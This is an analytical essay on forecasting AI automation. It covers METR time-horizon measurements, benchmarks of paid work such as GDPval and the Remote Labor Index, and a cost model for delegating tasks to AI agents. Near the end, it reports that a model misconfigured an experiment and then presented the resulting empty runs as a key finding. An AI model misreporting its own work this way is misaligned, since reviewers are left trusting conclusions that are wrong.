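METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program checks whether the result is correct. Each model then makes six independent attempts at every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

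METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and a and b are constants for that model. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by b. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half, so log₂ t = a/b. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work by itself for two hours. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

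An employer will often want more than a 50% chance of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so on the logistic curve the task has to be ln 4 / b = 1.39/b doublings shorter than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first measurements of GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings, so b is about 0.57.

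A simpler assumption would be that the model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, which for GPT-5 gives 44 minutes. The two assumptions lead to quite different predictions:

| Time a person needs | Logistic curve | Constant rate of failure |
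|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 44 minutes | 72% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% | 25% |
| 23 hours | 13% | 0.1% |

The logistic column matches the 25-minute figure because b was calculated from it. But the gap between 25 and 44 minutes counts against a constant rate of failure, and so do METR's repeated attempts. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were accidents that could happen at any minute, nearly every task of this length would have mixed results, just as six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only 3% of the time.

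So a 50% chance of success mostly means that the model can do about half of the tasks. An employer gains little by having it retry a failed job, but could rely on it for the jobs it can do after finding out which those are.

The shape of the curve supports few further conclusions. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the same method to mathematical puzzles, treats the logistic formula as a convenient summary rather than a description of how reasoning fails on harder problems. The choice of curve matters most at very high reliability. For GPT-5, the logistic curve implies a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, while a constant rate of failure implies two minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks to estimate and could be distorted by a few faulty ones.

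### The series from 2025 to November 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models' time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. From 2023 onwards, the doubling time was 131 days on the new set (interval 107 to 161 days) and 165 days on the old one. From 2024 onwards, it was 89 days on the new set.

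Part of the difference comes from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line between them steeper.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
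| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All but the last of these figures date from January 2026, before METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March.

The intervals widen towards the bottom because few tasks were left that the models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

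METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set of tasks, including some that would take people far longer than the earlier ones and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

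At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The earlier *metr time horizons now 10x year* found the same rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computation and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figure shows no sign so far of that slowdown, or of faster growth than in 2024 and 2025. Its doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with METR's January estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024. Because the two estimates use different tasks, such a small difference is little evidence of either a slowdown or a speedup.

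Cotra followed this trend closely and still underestimated it. In January 2026 her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By November the best models were at roughly 40 hours, or one working week.

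### Work that needs judgement

A program can score nearly all of the tasks used to measure these horizons, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that require judgement and are relevant to whether AI can automate AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments.

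Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. A year earlier, METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", but it now rates those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the lack of any useful design, unless a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to use.

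Two kinds of task cannot establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. The philosophical test is also odd because philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. A low score might partly reflect the taste of the people who set the standard, as with the ambiguous questions in language benchmarks. The evaluation-design test is harder to dismiss because designing evaluations is METR's own job, and its researchers know which evaluations they would use.

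Cotra's concept of effective horizon length helps explain the difference between the two sets of results. A programming job may take a person 40 hours, but a program can check the result in minutes and run thousands of attempts in parallel. Choosing a research topic may take an afternoon, but it may be a year before anyone knows whether the choice was good. The programming job is much harder by METR's measure, but choosing the topic is harder by effective horizon length because the feedback arrives more slowly. If slow feedback is what holds models back, a trend in the length of programming tasks will be a poor guide to when they can choose research topics well.

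Developers can get feedback sooner by having experts grade research proposals or by training a model on the outcomes of past projects. This faster feedback may be good enough for a lot of research. The improvement in evaluation design suggests that slow feedback makes learning harder but doesn't prevent it.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the models, to the data. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 15 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 4 minutes.

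Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve mostly changes the estimates for models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of them, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the estimates are nearly the same as those from the straight line. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks not used to fit it more accurately than the straight line did, on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

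Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their method also estimates each model's general ability at these tasks without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's graph is therefore a good record of how quickly models have improved on these tasks, even where the figures in minutes are wrong. The agreement depends on the flat stretch being short, and tasks of weeks or months may not continue the straight line. If there is another flat stretch there, the horizon could grow from a week to a month with little improvement in ability. If there is a steep stretch, a large improvement in ability would lengthen the horizon only slightly.

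The human times are uncertain as well. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results with this uncertainty included. METR's times leave out failed attempts, and taking these into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

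The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the growth rate stays the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date models reach any given horizon by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate too. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the longest tasks would take an ordinary professional even longer than recorded, and the true horizon would have been growing faster than METR reports.

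The shortage of long tasks is a more serious weakness. The January 2026 set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace, so we could not have told from the graph whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend or behind it. The new tasks should help, but METR can afford to time fewer people on longer tasks.

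None of these checks can show that the horizon applies to work other than software. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some domains the measure barely works. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time people needed for video-understanding tasks barely predicted whether models would succeed at them.

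Even within software, most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and models do worse on messier work. They also do worse when people judge the whole result than when automated tests do. Naam (2026) says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report from internal work.

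A forecaster who takes the task-automation view can use a separate horizon for each kind of work, as long as somebody measures them. The general-intelligence view requires horizons to rise together across domains, but METR has tracked only software and closely related work in detail.

### A horizon of a month or a year

METR counts work as one long task only if people cannot easily divide it into smaller ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks. A model with a one-month horizon would have to carry a single project through, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault, while keeping track of what it had already tried. That would be strong evidence that the poor long-term memory Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5 no longer prevents extended technical work. A one-year horizon would cover most of the software that one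 person could write alone. If the trend continues, models will reach it less than two years after reaching a one-week horizon.

Reliability would still be an issue. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, a model with a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, would have an 80% horizon of about nine weeks and a 99% horizon of about seven hours. A company might use such a model to attempt ten ambitious projects, knowing that about half would fail, but it would be less willing to let the model rebuild its payroll system unsupervised.

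METR's task times also come from people new to the project. METR compares these people to a new employee or a freelance contractor, who may spend much of the first week learning how the existing code works. An employee who has worked on that code for years might finish a one-month task in a fraction of the time. So a one-month horizon would not mean that AI could do an experienced employee's work for a month, especially since much of that work also involves other people.

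By then the measurement might be little more than an estimate. If METR had four people attempt each of 50 one-year tasks, they would need 200 years of skilled work in total, and models would have advanced long before they finished. METR would have to rely on experts' guesses, as it already did for 26 of its 31 longest tasks. The comparison also becomes less clear, because people rarely work alone for a year. They ask colleagues for help, learn new skills and change the goal when they discover it was wrong.

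Even a well-measured one-year horizon on programming tasks would not settle whether AI can do work with slow feedback. Tests like METR's evaluation-design task would be more informative. METR could mix models' designs with its own researchers' designs, hide who wrote which, and count how many of each its staff go on to use. If staff used both equally often, that would be better evidence about AI's judgement than several more doublings of the time horizon.

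## Testing models on economically useful tasks

METR's time horizons mostly measure work on software. A forecaster who takes the task-automation view also needs to know how well models do at accounting, design, nursing and sales. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from paid work. These benchmarks rely on the premise that useful work can be divided into testable tasks.

### How work divides into tasks

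A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as preparing a quotation for a customer. A job is the set of tasks one person does for an employer, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. Most research on automation takes its tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. O*NET groups these tasks into 2,087 detailed work activities, 332 intermediate ones and 41 general ones (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026, *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*).

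O*NET also rates how frequent, important and relevant each task is to the occupation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used these ratings to give task i the weight

wᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ, where aᵢ = (frequency/7 + importance/5 + relevance/100) / 3.

The divisors are the highest possible ratings. If an occupation had only two tasks, with *a* equal to 0.9 and 0.6, the first would have a weight of 60%. These weights are not shares of working time or pay, so a model that could do tasks making up half the total weight would not necessarily save half the wages.

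A list of tasks can miss much of a job, as it does in journalism. The language researcher who criticised Finnveden's use of human scores pointed out that writing the article is a small part of the work. A journalist also decides what is newsworthy, whom to contact, what to ask them, which of them to trust and when to withhold a name. She builds relationships with sources over years, and her employer answers for what she publishes. Without all this, the researcher argued, the job is mostly paraphrasing other people's reports, which was already easy to automate. Finnveden agreed that even a model trained with a million times as much computation as GPT-3 would not do such jobs as well as a person.

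A database can list "interview sources" as a task, but that task is hard to test separately because a source's answers depend on the questions, and a surprising answer may change what the story is about. Benchmark makers could hire actors to play the sources, but it is much cheaper to give a model a folder of notes and grade the article. The main benchmarks of paid work all take this approach.

### GDPval

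OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, pharmacists, customer service representatives and journalists. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the digital occupations with the largest total wages, counting an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, by weight, were computer-based. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

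For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with the expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, since xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

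Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including only about 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23%, they preferred GPT-5's version.

An employer still has to find out which pieces are good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time this takes if an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task whenever it falls short:

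expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and w the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 246 = 360 minutes. So a model that worked 90 times as fast as the expert saved only about 11% of the expert's time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have finished sooner without any help.

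Even a model that always won would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast if every review still took 109 minutes. This calculation somewhat understates the speed-up because it ignores the time that supervisors spend checking people's work.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from work that clients had already bought. They paid freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork for copies of past projects. Each of the benchmark's 240 projects includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while a few large projects raise the averages to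 29 hours and $633.

Three evaluators judge whether the model's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The best of the first six systems, an agent called Manus, passed on six projects, or 2.5%. About 46% of the systems' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete (one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes) and 18% included corrupted files.

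The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the models' work became more complex.

Scores barely moved at first, and the record was still only about 4% in February 2026. They then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newest leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. The two models are one project apart, 51 to 50, which is too small a difference to rank them.

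Some of the rise comes from improvements to the test set-up. In the first tests, models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. They now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent also criticises each piece of work, and the first agent revises it. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after earlier improvements to the set-up, so a better set-up alone did not produce the later scores. Fable 5 also scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, which got 8.3% in the same kind of set-up, although Fable 5 had three times the budget per project.

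The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current models are not good at using that kind of software. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing models but not for estimating how much work they can do.

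### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

Both papers date from October 2025, but they give very different impressions of AI's abilities.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

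Differences in grading probably explain little of the gap. GDPval's graders chose the work they preferred, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The evaluators also required that work to satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did, which is a stricter standard than acceptance alone, since clients accept plenty of work that is not the best available. Brand and Burnham consider the two methods similar.

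The two benchmarks also gave models similar amounts of information. Both supplied everything needed to do the task, which is unusual in an office. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Freelance briefs leave more to taste, though. Mazeika and colleagues found that a design could meet every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional, so they stopped using checklists.

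The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, but that can't explain much of the gap in scores by itself. Models did best on GDPval tasks of under two hours and worse on longer ones, but on the Remote Labor Index their success does not fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly. They still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, yet they finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. METR's method of summarising a model by a time horizon therefore does not work on this benchmark.

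The type of output seems to matter most. The freelance projects that models completed were largely sound editing, image generation, report writing and charts made with code. Models failed at work that requires looking at a moving or three-dimensional object, noticing what is wrong and fixing it. A milder version of this problem appeared in GDPval, where over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The squares disappeared when the researchers told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them. The new prompt also raised its win rate by five percentage points, which suggests that some of its failures came from not checking its work rather than from a lack of ability.

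The software also made the tasks harder. The agents used Linux computers, which do not run professional programs such as Photoshop, and some agents had to make videos with a separate generator that was bad at rendering text.

The gap between the best scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index grew from 45 percentage points in October 2025 to 70 in February 2026. It has probably narrowed since then, because the best Remote Labor Index score is now 21%, and the best GDPval score would have to be above 91% for the gap to be as wide as it was in February. Models still fail at almost four in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

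Newer tests of professional work give results between the two. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones, as on a real office computer. The best model scored 30% in February 2026. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard, which covers tasks from 55 sub-industries, the best agent passes 45.9% of tasks but has an average score of 77.4%. Models often get most of a task right but not all of it. Such work may be very useful to an employer or not useful at all, depending on how hard the remaining mistakes are to find.

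### The Open Source Economic Index

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use tasks that people wrote or collected for the purpose. Somerstep and colleagues think this partly explains the disagreement, so they built their Open Source Economic Index directly on O*NET's tasks. Half of the index measures what people use AI for, based on about 1.7 million English ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The researchers used a model to pick out the 47% related to work, then matched those to O*NET tasks. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks. Many of the conversations are with old models such as GPT-3.5, so this figure may be well below current use.

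The other half tests ability, using almost 5,000 workplace requests that a model generated from 130 O*NET tasks in nine occupations. Each request comes with a list of the software tools an agent should use and the details it should enter. Kimi K2.5, the model tested, made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It did better at following the overall procedure, averaging 4.08 out of 5. If a request needs three calls and errors are independent, a model that gets 60% of calls right will get all three right only 22% of the time.

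In about 3,200 further trials, the researchers left important details out of the request, so the agent had to ask a simulated user for them. It usually asked for only some of what it needed. The user's help improved the agent's overall procedure but made its individual tool calls less accurate.

This design makes it cheap to test thousands of tasks, but it involves almost no people. Kimi K2.5 wrote the requests, attempted them, and simulated both the user and the software tools, and an AI judge graded the results. Given the Center for AI Safety's experience with an AI judge, the absolute scores deserve little weight. The finding that procedures were sound but details were careless is more believable, because it does not depend on where the judge sets the passing standard.

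### Finnveden's list of automatable work

Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* predicted that once models came close to the ceiling on the 2020 benchmarks, they could easily be adapted to customer service, personal assistance and research assistance, including routine programming. Models are now close enough to the ceiling on many of those benchmarks to check this prediction.

He was right about routine code. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, where models fix problems in public software projects, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and 98% on the hard version. Models do less well on other parts of a programmer's work. The best scores on Scale Labs' benchmarks are 67% for writing production-quality tests and 59% for reorganising code without changing what it does.

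Research assistance is also largely achievable for language models. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and report writing and data collection were among the few kinds of freelance project that models could already complete in 2025. The main concern is accuracy, since every model in the first GDPval tests sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

Customer service is harder to judge, because the Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves talking to clients. GDPval includes written enquiries, such as an email asking about a government savings plan, but a representative also has to hold a conversation. The best model scores about 80% on a test of whether agents notice missing information and ask for it, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%. The best score on a test of multi-turn spoken conversations is 60%. So models can probably answer most written questions, but a caller with a complicated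 problem would still often need a person.

Personal assistance depends on reliability. Finnveden thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be acceptable for cheap purchases, since someone who ordered something every day would get the wrong item a few times a year at most. The best score on a test of using real software tools is 88%, a failure rate of 12%. Ordering groceries is easier than most tasks in that test, so the error rate for everyday errands should be lower, but the test doesn't show that it is below 1%.

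The language researcher doubted that any of this would matter much. To let a model handle customer service, a company has to connect the model to its records and write down its rules about refunds and privacy. After that, customers could do most things themselves on a website. Finnveden agreed that automating the work on his list would not amount to transformative AI. He was surprised that the internet had not made researchers more productive, and concluded that a tool has to save time on a very wide range of tasks before it speeds up research noticeably.

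### What the tests leave out

GDPval's nine sectors produce about three-quarters of US GDP, but workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. The 220 tasks that experts graded correspond to 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for those occupations, or 14%. If pay were spread evenly over the listed tasks, those 208 would account for about $420 billion, or 1.5% of GDP.

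A small sample of tasks can represent a large economy only if it is close to random. GDPval's sample leaves out tasks that involve physical work, communication between people, personal data, a company's own software or a lot of unwritten know-how. These omissions matter most in some of the largest occupations. Registered nurses and general managers together earn $800 billion, more than a quarter of the $3 trillion. Surprisingly, GDPval counts nurses as digital workers. A model that writes an excellent summary of a patient's condition has done only part of a nurse's job, which also includes turning patients over in bed and noticing when they look worse than the day before.

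The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes teamwork, tutoring and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Most of the projects are up to five years old, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting as clients use more AI. A fixed set of old projects suits Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which refers to the jobs of 2016, but is less suitable for predicting how much freelance work people will still get.

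Physical work needs separate tests, because progress on GDPval is almost no help in predicting when a machine will be able to rewire an old house. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), robots still struggle in places that haven't been set up for them, although self-driving vehicles are already in use on a large scale.

Relationships and responsibility are harder to test. A sales manager's customers may stay because they have trusted her for ten years, and a blind comparison of two sales proposals removes that advantage. The language researcher argued that people in many jobs, like judges, have to justify and answer for their decisions, and that companies might demand higher reliability from a machine because all the blame would fall on its makers and operators. Finnveden accepted this for judges but doubted that it would hold back the automation of most other work, because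 for a couple of centuries people have been handing tasks to machines that can't be held responsible. He expected the need for accountability to raise the standard of reliability somewhat, but not drastically.

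## From success on tests to work done without people

Finnveden and the language researcher disagreed mainly about how reliable a model has to be before anyone can use it. The researcher thought accuracy was rarely the deciding factor, because somebody also has to specify the task, connect the model to other software and take responsibility for its mistakes. Finnveden thought a model would be usable in many jobs even if it was occasionally wrong. AI companies now publish data on the work their staff give to models, and METR has timed programmers working with and without AI, so we can check both positions against real work.

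### The 2020 exchange about reliability

The researcher argues that because programs depend on one another, a small error rate in one component can do disproportionate damage to the whole system. For example, a payroll program might get the number of hours someone worked from a timekeeping program. If a model sits between them and reports minutes instead once in a thousand times, the payroll program will pay that person 60 times too much. The researcher cited Tesla's self-driving group as an example of how hard it is to make a neural network dependable enough for other software to rely on.

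The researcher thought that for many general tasks, models might be worth using only at nearly perfect accuracy, where Finnveden's curves could break down. Or models might already have been accurate enough in 2020, with accountability and poor conventional software holding automation back. In both cases, a forecaster learns little about timing from a rising benchmark score. One example was Google Duplex, a system that phones businesses and imitates a person making a reservation. Sensible standards for online booking would make it unnecessary. The researcher conceded that Duplex might also support the opposite view, since it gets around bad software by brute force.

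Finnveden agreed that accuracy above 99.99% is very hard to reach, and that it matters when a network is steering a heavy vehicle in public. He doubted that most work requires such accuracy. People used Google Translate, spell checkers and the answer box above Google's search results even though all of them were less than 99% reliable. An error rate of 0.1% to 1% seemed fine to him for all the assistant jobs on his list. He also expected a model that scored 90% on most benchmarks to be right at least 99% of the time in ordinary use, because benchmark makers choose difficult and ambiguous questions.

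He was less worried about connecting models to software. He thought that once a model could handle the ambiguities of ordinary language, engineers could teach it in less than a year to issue commands to other programs, and that at worst it could use the same screens and menus as people. Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, now routinely issue commands to other programs, though they still make mistakes.

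The researcher's strongest point was that people are reliable at work because they understand the rules and know what is at stake, and that this context is very difficult to put into a test. Turning a valuable task into a faithful benchmark is therefore a large part of automating it. Once someone has done that, the task may already be automated or may not need much better AI. If this is right, benchmarks overrepresent the tasks that are easiest to automate, and success on them will overstate success on other tasks.

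### When delegation pays

How reliable a model must be depends on what it costs to check its work and to repair its mistakes. Let H be the cost of having a person do the task, p the chance that the model succeeds, c the cost of running the model and v the cost of checking the result. If somebody checks every result and redoes the failures, delegating costs c + v + (1 − p)H on average. That is less than H when

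c + v < pH.

The estimate of time saved on GDPval had the same form, but GDPval's tasks were written for a benchmark. There are now figures for p from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

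If we take three and six hours as typical lengths for the two groups, the rule gives the most that running the agent and checking its work can cost, in researcher time, before delegation stops paying:

| Length of task | Month | Success rate | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | March | 23% | 41 minutes |
| 3 hours | October | 46% | 83 minutes |
| 6 hours | March | 13% | 47 minutes |
| 6 hours | October | 35% | 126 minutes |

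An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be well worth using. Each success on the longer tasks saves more time, so they leave more time for checking even though the agent succeeds less often. But a six-hour task usually takes longer to check, too.

The agent's cost is no longer trivial. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. That comes to about $50 per hour of running time, though this is only a rough estimate because it divides a median by an average. If a researcher costs $200 an hour, an hour of agent time costs as much as 15 minutes of the researcher's time, which must be subtracted from the 83 minutes.

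The simple rule also undervalues agents in one respect, because it counts every task that needed help as a failure. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September, found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If agents finish another 30% of three-hour tasks after someone spends half an hour helping, each of those tasks saves two and a half hours. Averaged over all three-hour tasks, that adds 45 minutes to the break-even cost. This is useful to an employer, but someone still has to be available to help.

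Success rates vary widely with the type of work. OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). If both rates held for three-hour tasks, the break-even overhead would be 142 minutes for monitoring and 45 minutes for writing the code.

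How easily a person can check a model's work can matter as much as how often the model succeeds. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier test on Epoch AI's own work, in which the leading models met 65% of the requirements that employees have to meet. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, generating basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step. The model doesn't need to succeed every time because a person can see at a glance whether a chart is right.

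### Errors that nobody notices

The rule so far assumes that checking catches every failure. Suppose that a share u of failures gets through, and that each of these eventually costs D. An unnoticed failure avoids the cost of redoing the work but causes the damage instead, so delegation pays when

c + v < pH − (1 − p) · u · (D − H).

Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of succeeding at a three-hour task. If every failure is caught and a person redoes the work, delegation saves an expected 83 minutes. If one failure in ten is missed and takes 30 hours to fix later instead of three hours now, the expected loss is 0.54 × 0.1 × 27 hours, or about 87 minutes. That outweighs the saving even if the agent and the checking are free. With a 79% chance of success, the same assumptions leave an expected saving of 108 minutes before counting the agent and the checking.

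Hong and colleagues give an example of an error that a reviewer could easily miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The result would have looked plausible to someone who read only the write-up. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to look at the individual runs and ask why so many were empty, which takes some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

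If nobody checks the work at all, v is zero and every failure gets through. The condition then becomes

1 − p < (H − c)/D.

The highest error rate an employer can tolerate is the saving from delegation divided by the damage from a mistake. Delegating the order for a household item might save someone $2 worth of time, and a mistake might cost $20 to fix, so a 10% error rate would be tolerable. If automating a payroll step saves $5 and a mistake costs $50,000, the model can fail only once in 10,000 times. An error rate of 1%, the upper end of Finnveden's range, is therefore tolerable if a mistake costs no more than about 100 times the saving, and 0.1%, the lower end, is tolerable up to about 1,000 times. People also make unnoticed mistakes. If a person makes equally costly ones at a rate e, the tolerable error rate for the model rises by e.

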